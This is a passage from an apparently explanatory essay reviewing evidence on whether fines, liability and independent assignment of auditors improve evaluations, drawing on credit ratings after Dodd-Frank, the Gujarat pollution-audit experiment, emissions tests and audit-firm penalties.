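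Unlike a parent, an audit firm already makes decisions by comparing costs, and its contract and professional rules define what it owes. A fine can't make the relationship commercial, because it already was. The argument applies better to individual auditors, many of whom presumably take pride in doing the job properly. If their managers begin to discuss missed faults mainly as a legal expense, they may lose some of that pride. Studies of parents can't show how often this happens in firms.

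Firms can also treat a fine as an ordinary business cost, paying it out of their income and changing nothing. Hodge thought some British audit firms would see the record fines as a typical risk of doing business, in line with their rising fees. In Becker's account, a fine is supposed to work like a price, and the mistake is to set it lower than the harm it is meant to prevent. A regulator can respond by raising the fine above the firm's gain, or by using a penalty that a firm can't easily budget for, such as a suspension like PwC's, which a firm can't pay to get out of.

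### Liability large enough to destroy a firm

Pritchard argues that exposing audit firms to billion-dollar judgments may weaken the two incentives for good audits that he identifies besides litigation, which are reputation and regulation. He offered this as a preliminary argument in 2005, three years after Congress created the PCAOB.

Pritchard argues that a regulator is better placed than a court to judge an audit, because its inspectors have the expertise and can read the working papers before anything goes wrong. A lawsuit usually follows a company's collapse or a restatement, and neither shows clearly that the auditor was careless. The managers may have hidden the fraud well, and a restatement can even be a sign that the current auditor is unusually diligent. Audit teams also grow close to the managers they work with, which affects their judgement in ways they find hard to notice or correct.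 Pritchard thinks that punishing firms for such errors mostly raises audit fees, and that shareholders end up paying both the higher fees and the lawyers.

Pritchard cites some evidence that expert review and reputation can reinforce each other without lawsuits. Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another's procedures. Firms with clean reviews later had a net gain of 3.5% in clients, while firms with adverse reviews had a net loss of 6.8%. The comparison may overstate the effect of the reviews, because badly run firms might have lost clients anyway.

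Litigation can hinder this kind of review. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, could not compel an audit firm's clients to hand over evidence. Those clients had good reason to keep quiet, since whatever they disclosed might have helped someone sue them.

Very severe sanctions can also go unused. Expulsion from the AICPA would effectively have ended a firm's work for public companies, and Pritchard believes the AICPA was reluctant to expel anyone for that reason. The *Washington Post* found that it disciplined only 20% of the accountants whom the SEC had found to have committed professional misconduct. The severity of the sanction may explain some of this leniency, but accountants also ran the AICPA and may have been lenient because they were judging their colleagues.

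The collapse of Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, is the extreme case. Prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice after it shredded documents about its client Enron, an energy company. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but the firm had fallen apart long before then. Pritchard cites a study by Eisenberg and Macey (2004) that found no significant difference between Andersen's performance and that of its peers. If they were right, the collapse frightened other firms without showing them how to audit better. It also left only four firms of that size, which gives prosecutors a reason to hesitate before destroying another.

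Pritchard proposes that auditors should be liable in securities fraud cases only if they knew about the fraud. That would protect honest firms from ruinous claims, but it would also protect auditors who avoided discovering fraud by skipping tests. A cap on damages, as in Partnoy's version of strict liability, is a better solution because it removes the threat to the firm's survival and still makes carelessness expensive. Pritchard's own criticism of the AICPA supports this approach, since he thought it needed fines and other moderate sanctions that it would be willing to use.

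### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

The best-known evidence that liability can make evaluations worse comes from the rest of Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's study. The rating agencies had given high ratings to mortgage investments that defaulted in large numbers in 2007 and 2008. Before Dodd-Frank, they could usually defend a rating as an opinion protected by the First Amendment, and a claimant had to show that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The Act let a claim go ahead if the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, and made it easier for the SEC to penalise the agencies.

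A credit rating agency can expect legal trouble if it gives a good rating to a company that then defaults, but it is unlikely to be sued over a poor rating for a company that stays solvent. It can therefore protect itself by giving lower ratings across the board. Investors would notice and give less weight to its downgrades.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested this with 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of American companies outside finance, from January 2006 to May 2012. About 18,600 came before the Act and 8,000 after it. They measured three things:

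- **Rating levels.** After the Act, the odds that a bond had a speculative-grade rating, meaning one below the level that many investors treat as safe, were 1.19 times as high for companies with similar finances.
- **False warnings.** The odds of a speculative-grade rating for a bond that did not default within a year were 1.84 times as high. That corresponds to a rise of about 14 percentage points in the probability.
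- **Information content.** Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and by 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% after, though this difference was only weakly significant. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

The Act applied to every agency at the same time, so the study had no unaffected agencies for comparison and compared industries instead. Earlier research suggested that Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, protect their reputations more where their smaller rival Fitch has little business. After the Act, the odds of a false warning were more than eight times as high as before in the quarter of industries with the lowest Fitch share, and 1.35 times as high in the rest. The effects on ratings also grew stronger as the Act came closer to passing.

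The study's result depends on how well its statistical model adjusts for the economic recovery. Without adjustment for companies' finances, average ratings rose after the Act and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, because the economy was recovering. The study also defines false warnings very broadly. Most speculative-grade bonds don't default within a year, so correctly rating a bond as fairly risky would usually count as a false warning. The results held when Dimitrov and colleagues allowed two years for a default and counted only lower ratings, but most such bonds still don't default.

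The sample also contained no bonds that defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating. Those are the errors Congress most wanted to prevent, so the study could detect the harm from extra caution but not its main benefit.

### Later studies of the same ratings

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, disputes the finding that ratings got worse. He compared ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with those from mid-2009 to 2013, and tested whether they ranked companies correctly by risk, how often they missed defaults, how stable they were and how early they gave warning. Before the crisis, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted had carried an investment-grade rating a year earlier. Afterwards none had. The ranking of companies by risk improved, and false warnings became less common after the crisis, even after adjustment for companies' finances.

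deHaan agrees that lenders relied less on ratings, but he blames the agencies' damaged reputation. Their disastrous mortgage ratings, he argues, made people doubt their corporate ratings too. Reliance on Fitch, which had attracted less criticism, fell less than reliance on the other two agencies, and lenders began to use ratings more again in the later years. His results don't show that liability improved the ratings, because public criticism and new regulation were also putting pressure on the agencies.

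Even the finding about downgrades depends on the period used for comparison. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, compared the years before the crisis, the crisis and the years after the Act. For companies outside finance, bond prices fell by 0.70% around a downgrade before the crisis and by 1.10% after the Act, so downgrades had become more informative. The largest reactions came during the crisis, which Dimitrov and colleagues included in their "before" period. That may explain much of the disagreement. For banks and other financial companies, which are harder to assess, the reaction shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%.

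Downgrades may also have become less informative to investors because Dodd-Frank ended an exemption that had let companies share private information with the agencies. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) reports that downgrades afterwards became more likely to follow companies' public earnings announcements. A downgrade that repeats what investors have just read will move prices less, whether or not the agency fears a lawsuit.

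The strongest evidence for deterrence concerns upgrades, where the agencies had the most to fear. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) found that, after the Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, mainly in industries with a high risk of litigation. Upgrades became less likely to be followed by a reversal or a default, while decisions to downgrade hardly changed. The demand for more documentary evidence seems to have improved the work here, contrary to what the multiple-task argument suggests.

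Extra caution can still harm the companies being evaluated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating. The two researchers attribute this to fear of a further downgrade. Some of those companies may have been borrowing too much before, so the reduction is not necessarily a loss to society.

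Together, these studies make it doubtful that liability reduced the overall accuracy of corporate ratings. They better support the narrower claim that lopsided penalties make evaluators reluctant to give good news. That reluctance can be useful when the client pays for the rating and wants a high one, because it offsets the pressure to give one, but it becomes harmful once the penalty outweighs that pressure.

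A regulator could avoid guessing where that point lies by penalising unduly harsh ratings as well as generous ones. Dodd-Frank already requires rating agencies to disclose how accurate their past ratings were. These records could support a penalty only if they covered many bonds over several years, because defaults are rare and one company staying solvent does not prove that its low rating was wrong.

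## The case for changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

People who blame poor evaluations on the client paying for them expect little from bigger fines. The client can reward every favourable report by hiring the evaluator again, while fines are rare and come late. This reward is the "business gained by leniency" in the inequality that sets how large a penalty has to be. A government can try to outweigh the reward with penalties, or remove it by having someone other than the client choose and pay the evaluator.

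Pritchard's point that auditors grow close to the managers they work with also supports changing who chooses them. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggested in 1997 that such auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, and a bigger fine won't deter a bias the auditor hasn't noticed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested the argument with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator in an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and describe the pollution controls.

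On paper, these auditors faced strict rules and serious penalties. The board recertified audit teams every two years. It could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void the auditor's reports for other factories. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

Many auditors seem to have ignored these rules, because they charged too little to cover the cost of taking all the samples. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

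The board believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review, so an auditor who invented a reading had little reason to expect anyone to check it. Manufacturers sued to have the scheme scrapped, arguing that the board had never used the reports. They lost in 2010, when the High Court told the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

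### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new audit scheme, while the control group kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new scheme, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew back-checks were possible but not where or when they would happen.

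In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged the results separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks on average, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

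Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the control group without warning. The researchers used these results only to measure accuracy and did not pass them to the board. They could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both sets of rules.

### More honest readings

Auditors in the control group reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits, but the true figure was about 56%, according to the back-checks. The researchers treat the 29-percentage-point difference as false reports of compliance.

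Auditors reported that 73% of control factories had particle levels in their boiler smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% of the factories in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean factory had no reason to make it look dirtier, so many auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

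| | Control group | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the limits, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limits, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

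False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new scheme, but auditors still reported far more factories just below the particle limit than the back-checks found.

The improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of factories. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new scheme than in the control group, compared with 15 points for all firms. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm's readings against the back-checks, found an effect in the same direction but was less precise (p = 0.12).

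These results count against the psychological explanation, at least in Gujarat. A biased auditor might have taken samples and read them generously, but would not have charged less than the samples cost. The same firms also reported honestly at some factories and misreported at others, which suggests that the misreporting was deliberate.

### Less pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

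The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories, which had started far above the limits, made most of the reductions in pollution. Honest audits probably had the most effect on these factories because the board was much more likely to punish them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut the factory's power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a factory was less than 50% over the limit.

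The size of the reduction depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because those factories had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

### Independence or deterrence

Gujarat's auditors had risked losing their certification for years, but this had not kept them honest. That is evidence against the view that a severe penalty in the rulebook is enough, but not clearly against Becker's theory, in which a penalty deters only if offenders have some chance of receiving it. The back-checks created that chance. Accuracy pay also worked much like a small, prompt fine, since an auditor who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit.

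The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee, skip the work and take a bribe. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an independent auditor would be tempted to skip the sampling.

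Some separate evidence suggests that auditors in the new scheme were still understating pollution before accuracy pay began. Reported pollution had been falling through the first year, but it jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the control group when accuracy pay started. This evidence is not experimental, because every auditor in the scheme moved to accuracy pay at the same time. The number of audit firms in the scheme also rose from 18 to 27 that year, so a change in the mix of firms may explain part of the jump.

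Accuracy pay cannot be the whole explanation, though. Auditors in the new scheme reported more pollution than those in the control group from the first season, a year before accuracy pay began. The amounts were also too small. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual shortcuts did, while only 17,500 rupees were at stake.

Something else must have persuaded auditors to do the work. They may have expected the board to decertify anyone the back-checks exposed, which would be deterrence. Or they may have been willing to work honestly once clients could no longer reward them for doing otherwise, as supporters of independence would predict. Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only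 when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The most useful evidence comes from the control group, where factories still chose and paid their auditors. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had a factory back-checked reported more accurately at control factories, apparently because they had realised that back-checks could happen there too. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it holds, a believable chance of being caught improved audits without any change in who paid for them.

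A larger experiment could separate the effects of independent assignment and back-checks by giving some factories only an assigned auditor, others only back-checks, others both and the rest neither. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately. For now, the Gujarat result supports penalties with frequent checks about as well as it supports independent assignment. It does not support raising penalties while leaving the checks as they are.

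### Emissions tests at a fixed price

Gujarat's reform fixed auditors' fees and stopped plants from choosing their auditors at the same time. New York State's vehicle emissions tests have only a fixed fee. The state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose the station. If a fixed fee were enough to keep testers honest, the number of rival stations nearby should not have affected the results.

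Car inspection stations passed more cars when they had competitors nearby. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one in every hundred failures turned into a pass. The first competitor had about three times that effect. Stations wanted to keep customers because they also sold repairs, which could bring in more than $2,000 a year per car. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

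Several details point to competition for customers as the cause. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition made stations more lenient with cars built in 2000 or earlier, whose tests a mechanic could more easily manipulate by erasing fault codes, but had almost no effect on newer cars. It also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch stations.

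These stations faced real penalties. In 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, and covered every station at least once. They revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. Customers still influenced the results, though the stations might have been far more lenient without the audits. Officials also checked much less often than the researchers did in Gujarat. The stations tested about seven million cars a year, or roughly a thousand for every audit, whereas the Gujarat scheme back-checked one reading in five.

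### Bond ratings when issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during the four years in between.

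When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improving economy can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

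S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study with similar results, Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

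Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give a rating agency more private information. Bonsall found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those that charged investors. On this view, S&P's ratings were too low before it charged issuers because it knew less about the companies, so its higher ratings afterward were not necessarily worse.

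The study of the 1974 switch is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate. S&P raised ratings only where it had a stronger motive to please issuers. Better information does not obviously explain that pattern, though it might if private information was most useful for the same bonds. In Gujarat, the researchers could test whether audit reports were accurate by measuring the pollution themselves.

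### Carbon offsets

A company can offset its emissions by buying credits from a project that reduces emissions elsewhere, such as by protecting a forest. An auditor must first approve the project, and the project's developer chooses and pays the auditor. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, report that most of the projects researchers have examined closely delivered far smaller benefits than claimed. They blame "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" in the client's favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

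Giles and Coglianese examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had approved at least one of these projects. Giles called the result "evidence of a structural problem with the auditing program" in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

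The 64% figure shows that the failures were not confined to a few careless firms, so striking off the worst auditors would not have solved the problem. But it does not measure how often auditors fail, because Giles and Coglianese chose projects that earlier research had identified as exaggerated and counted an auditor even if it had approved only one of them. They also had no comparison group of auditors whom someone else had chosen and paid.

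The difficulty of the work is another possible cause. A credit is sound only if the reduction would not have happened without the project. Giles and Coglianese, quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*, write that no measurement can prove this, so auditors have to judge whether the developer's assumptions are credible. An independent auditor would have less reason to accept convenient assumptions but would still be guessing. Back-checks would also be less useful than in Gujarat, because the second auditor would have to make the same guess.

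### What independent assignment could fix

The Gujarat scheme could in principle work wherever many clients need the same kind of evaluation. Clients would pay a standard fee into a pool, and a regulator or an association of those who rely on the reports would assign and pay the evaluators. Supermarkets could run the pool for food safety audits, since they already require their suppliers to be audited.

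Changing who chooses and pays evaluators would have the most effect on those who skip tests or soften findings to keep a client. If the regulator had chosen and paid PwC, for example, the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi would have had much less to offer in return for a softer report.

Assigning auditors independently would not fix an audit whose scope is too narrow. Under the same scoring policy, an auditor assigned at random would still have taken no points off Jensen Farms for its untreated wash water. The body running the pool of auditors would also have to decide what an audit must cover.

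### After the experiment

The Gujarat board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the revised rules in January 2015. The new rules include random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic experts, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped fund the study. Software introduced in March 2015 assigns the auditors, so neither the board nor the auditors can decide who audits whom.

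J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* makes clear that the board adopted only some of what the researchers had tested. Neither J-PAL's account nor 3ie's lists accuracy pay among the changes or gives figures on whether auditors across the state now report honestly. Those figures would be valuable because the experiment lasted only two years and the researchers warned that its effects might weaken if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

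In its 2018 clean air programme, India's national government encouraged other states to copy the scheme. 3ie attributes Gujarat's decision to adopt it partly to unusual local conditions. The courts were already supervising pollution control there, citizens were campaigning about it, and even the factories and auditors agreed that the old system did not work.

### Cost

Independent audits cost more. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what control factories paid, partly because auditors in the control group were not doing all the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the back-checks and the factories' new pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They describe these numbers as "far from definitive". The cost figure excludes running the new equipment, and the benefits depend on uncertain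 estimates of the harm from pollution.

Yearly random assignment could suit other kinds of evaluation less well. A new financial auditor has to spend time learning a large company's books, and reassigning auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. This would save money but also give the auditor and the managers time to become close.

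### Weaker competition

An assigned evaluator can't win more work by being better or cheaper than its rivals. If careful and careless evaluators get the same number of jobs at the same fee, they have little reason to improve. Someone also has to set the fee without a market price as a guide, and could set it so low that evaluators skip tests or so high that clients overpay.

How much the loss of competition matters depends on what evaluators compete to offer. In New York's emissions tests, competition made the results less accurate. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* also cites Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), who found that bond ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. Losing that kind of competition would help. But some clients want accuracy. Even in Gujarat's old market, the researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accurate reports could charge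 more.

A pool could preserve some of this incentive by giving more work to evaluators who do well in back-checks. Removing the reward for leniency does not by itself reward accuracy. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that critics are wrong to expect accurate ratings merely because issuers no longer choose and pay the rating agency, and he suggests that revenue from investors might help.

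The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and defends the present system. It argues that agencies paid by issuers give investors a stronger and less biased signal than agencies paid by investors or sponsored by governments. As evidence, it notes that even among the mortgage investments at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But the default record does not answer the complaint that issuers' money inflates ratings, because an agency can rank investments in the right order and still rate all of them too highly.

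### Capture of whoever assigns the work

A factory that can no longer pressure its auditor may instead pressure the body that assigns auditors. Random assignment by software makes it hard to steer a lenient auditor to a particular factory, but officials can still certify only lenient firms, set the fee too low for proper work, appoint friendly back-checkers or ignore the reports. The Gujarat experiment did not test how well a government would resist such pressure, because the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for the pool themselves.

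The official who runs the scheme may also prefer favorable results, for example low pollution readings when the regulator has promised cleaner rivers. Publishing the back-check results would help, because outsiders could see whether accuracy was slipping.

Evaluators and clients who benefit from the present arrangement can also block a reform before it starts. When the United States Congress overhauled company auditing in 2002, three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, a milder step than random assignment, but Congress did not adopt it. Back-checks would probably meet less resistance, because clients could keep their evaluators. The tentative result from Gujarat's control group suggests that back-checks could still improve the work.

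## Whether financial auditors improve after lawsuits and fines

Most of the direct evidence on whether penalties make evaluators more careful comes from company audits. Investors can sue auditors, regulators inspect and fine them, and researchers can search decades of published accounts for mistakes. Lawsuits against audit firms are not random, so there is no experiment like Gujarat's, and every study has to separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of whatever led to it.

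### How researchers measure an audit

Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both finds a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. Outsiders can rarely observe either, so researchers use indirect signs of quality, such as restatements and auditors' warnings that a company may soon fail (going-concern opinions). They also look at accruals, the gap between the profit a company reports and the cash it takes in, because managers who inflate profits often do so through accruals.

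| Measure | Expected sign of a good audit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | The client rarely has to correct its accounts | Many errors never come to light, and a diligent new auditor may cause a restatement |
| Going-concern opinions | The auditor warns about the companies that fail | A nervous auditor can warn about everyone |
| Inspection deficiencies | Inspectors find few faults | Public reports do not name the clients, so outsiders can't match the faults to the accounts |
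| Audit fees | A higher fee pays for more work | A higher fee may be a surcharge for a risky client, or a reward for leniency |
| Accruals | Reported profit stays close to cash | A growing company can have large accruals for honest reasons |

Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, compared 14 common measures of audit quality with auditors' alleged failings. They read SEC cases about the audits of 141 companies and investors' lawsuits about another 153, excluding dismissed lawsuits. For comparison, they used companies whose managers, but not auditors, had faced similar accusations. The most common allegations against auditors were gathering too little evidence, in 200 cases, and lack of due care, in 177.

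Restatements were the best predictor, predicting all six of the most common allegations. Accruals also predicted all six when tested alone, but only one when the researchers included the other measures. Auditors faced fewer allegations when audit work made up a larger share of the client's total bill, which suggests that the fee was paying for effort.

Almost all the lawsuits ended in settlements, so the allegations may be wrong. The evidence that restatements reflect audit quality is also weaker than it looks. In a large sample of lawsuits over company accounts, Lennox and Li's *When Are Audit Firms Sued for Financial Reporting Failures* (2020) found no significant relation between restatements and the chance that investors also sued the auditor. Rajgopal and colleagues included SEC cases, which may explain why their results differed. Restatements are probably still the best measure for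 comparing large numbers of audits, but a small change in them is weak evidence about how carefully the auditors worked.

### After a lawsuit

The best-known study of whether lawsuits deter the auditors who are sued is Lennox and Li's *Accounting misstatements following lawsuits against auditors* (2014). It found that clients' accounts contained misstatements significantly less often if their audit firm had previously been sued than if it had not. This link was stronger in the offices accused in the lawsuits than in the same firms' other offices.

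The difference between offices makes some rival explanations less likely, because a new audit manual or tougher national inspections would have affected the whole firm. But the difference could still be due to regression to the mean. Investors are most likely to sue over an unusually bad year, and some recovery would have followed anyway. That recovery would be strongest in the accused offices, which is the same pattern deterrence would produce.

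An accused office might also drop its riskiest clients. Its record would improve, but the same misstatements could then occur under those clients' new auditors. A better test would follow only the clients who stayed and compare them with the clients of offices that had equally bad records but were not sued.

In Taiwan, the partners who sign an audit report are legally liable for it, so researchers can follow individual partners. The study *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners’ Audit Quality?* examined partners sued by Taiwan's investor protection centre. It counted two kinds of mistake: giving no going-concern warning to a company that then went bankrupt, and giving one to a company that survived.

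After a lawsuit, partners missed significantly fewer bankruptcies but gave about as many false warnings as before. If they had merely become more cautious, false warnings should have risen, so the study suggests that they learned from the lawsuit. By contrast, credit rating agencies, by some accounts, responded to greater liability by becoming harsher with everyone.

Most of the improvement came from partners who had been in court over a client that went bankrupt. They may have learned from the experience, but bankruptcies are rare enough that many of them would not have missed another one even without going to court. The centre's cases tend to involve large losses or harm to the public interest, so the result may not apply to a partner who faces a minor claim.

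### After fines for exam cheating

Improvement after a penalty is less likely to be luck when the regulator penalised the firm for something other than a bad audit, because the firm's audits need not have been unusually poor beforehand. In *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals*, Guo identified a set of such penalties, which followed cheating by staff at several of the largest audit firms. Staff had shared answers to compulsory training tests, and some at EY in the United States had cheated on the ethics exam that accountants take to qualify.

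The fines were large for the industry. EY paid the SEC a record $100 million in 2022, according to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld and Jensen, 2026). KPMG had paid $50 million in 2019, though its case also covered the illicit use of confidential data from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator.

Guo identified eight cases and compared the penalised audit firms with others before and after the penalty. The sample covered 5,243 companies listed in the United States between 2004 and 2023, or 37,050 company-years. Guo measured audit quality using adverse internal control opinions, in which an auditor reports a serious weakness in the client's own checks on its accounts. Auditors have a commercial reason to avoid giving these opinions, because clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor who does.

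After the penalties, the firms gave significantly more adverse opinions, but the size of the increase is unclear. Guo describes it as a 2.4% rise in the odds, which would lift the average rate from 6.9% to only about 7.1% and would hardly matter to investors. However, the study's equation appears to be linear, in which case the figure would mean a rise of 2.4 percentage points, a substantial change that amounts to about a third more adverse opinions.

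Several checks support the idea that the auditors were finding more problems:

- The penalised firms' adverse opinions tended to go to companies that later restated the same year's accounts, so the auditors were not just becoming harsher with everyone.
- The result held after Guo removed every company-year in which a client changed auditor, which makes dropped clients an unlikely explanation.
- Penalised and unpenalised firms had followed similar trends before the penalties, and the penalised firms' audits had been no worse while the cheating was going on.

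Audit fees also rose, which Guo attributes to extra work. This means that clients paid for at least some of the improvement.

The main weakness is timing, because only 5% of the observations come from after a penalty and regulators were pressing all auditors about internal controls during the same years. Other audit firms in the same countries also began giving more adverse opinions after a penalty. Guo treats this as a spillover, which would be evidence of general deterrence, but the pressure from regulators could also have caused it. The penalised firms changed more than the other firms did, so industry-wide pressure is unlikely to explain all of their change.

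Foreign members of the same networks did not improve, which suggests that auditors were reacting more to their own regulator than to the risk to their brand. A network such as KPMG consists of separate national firms that share a name, so if concern about the brand had been the main cause, the foreign firms should have improved too.

The fines did not end the cheating. In June 2025, the PCAOB fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million because hundreds of staff had shared test answers over several years. Applefeld and Jensen report that the cheating continued even after the firms learned of similar behaviour at another major audit firm.

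### A court judgment in China

Chinese auditors used to have little reason to fear lawsuits from investors. Many courts refused to hear a lawsuit over false accounts unless a regulator had already imposed a penalty or a criminal court had convicted someone. Regulatory penalties on audit firms were also small, averaging 1.28 million yuan between 2001 and 2018.

In August 2017, a Shanghai court held the audit firm BDO China jointly and severally liable for investors' losses in Shanghai DZH, which had inflated its 2013 profit by about 121 million yuan. The ruling meant investors could collect their whole loss from the auditor. By January 2018, they had claimed more than 380 million yuan, about a tenth of BDO's annual revenue and almost 300 times the average regulatory penalty.

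*Joint and several liability, litigation preconditions and audit quality* used the judgment to test general deterrence. It left out BDO's clients and compared other listed companies' accounts and audit reports for 2016 with those for 2017. BDO's competitors had done nothing wrong in the case and lost no reputation over it, so any change in their work probably came from fear of a similar judgment.

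Those auditors became less likely to give a clean opinion to a company with unusually large accruals. The companies' unexplained accruals also shrank, which suggests auditors were insisting on changes to the accounts as well as protecting themselves with harsher opinions. Both effects were larger in the four provinces where some courts had already let investors sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

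The comparison between provinces is the best part of the design, because a nationwide event would not obviously have affected those four provinces more than the others. The four provinces are also richer than most of China and have more private companies, but the results held when the researchers compared them only with provinces of similar economic size and, separately, when the researchers looked only at private companies.

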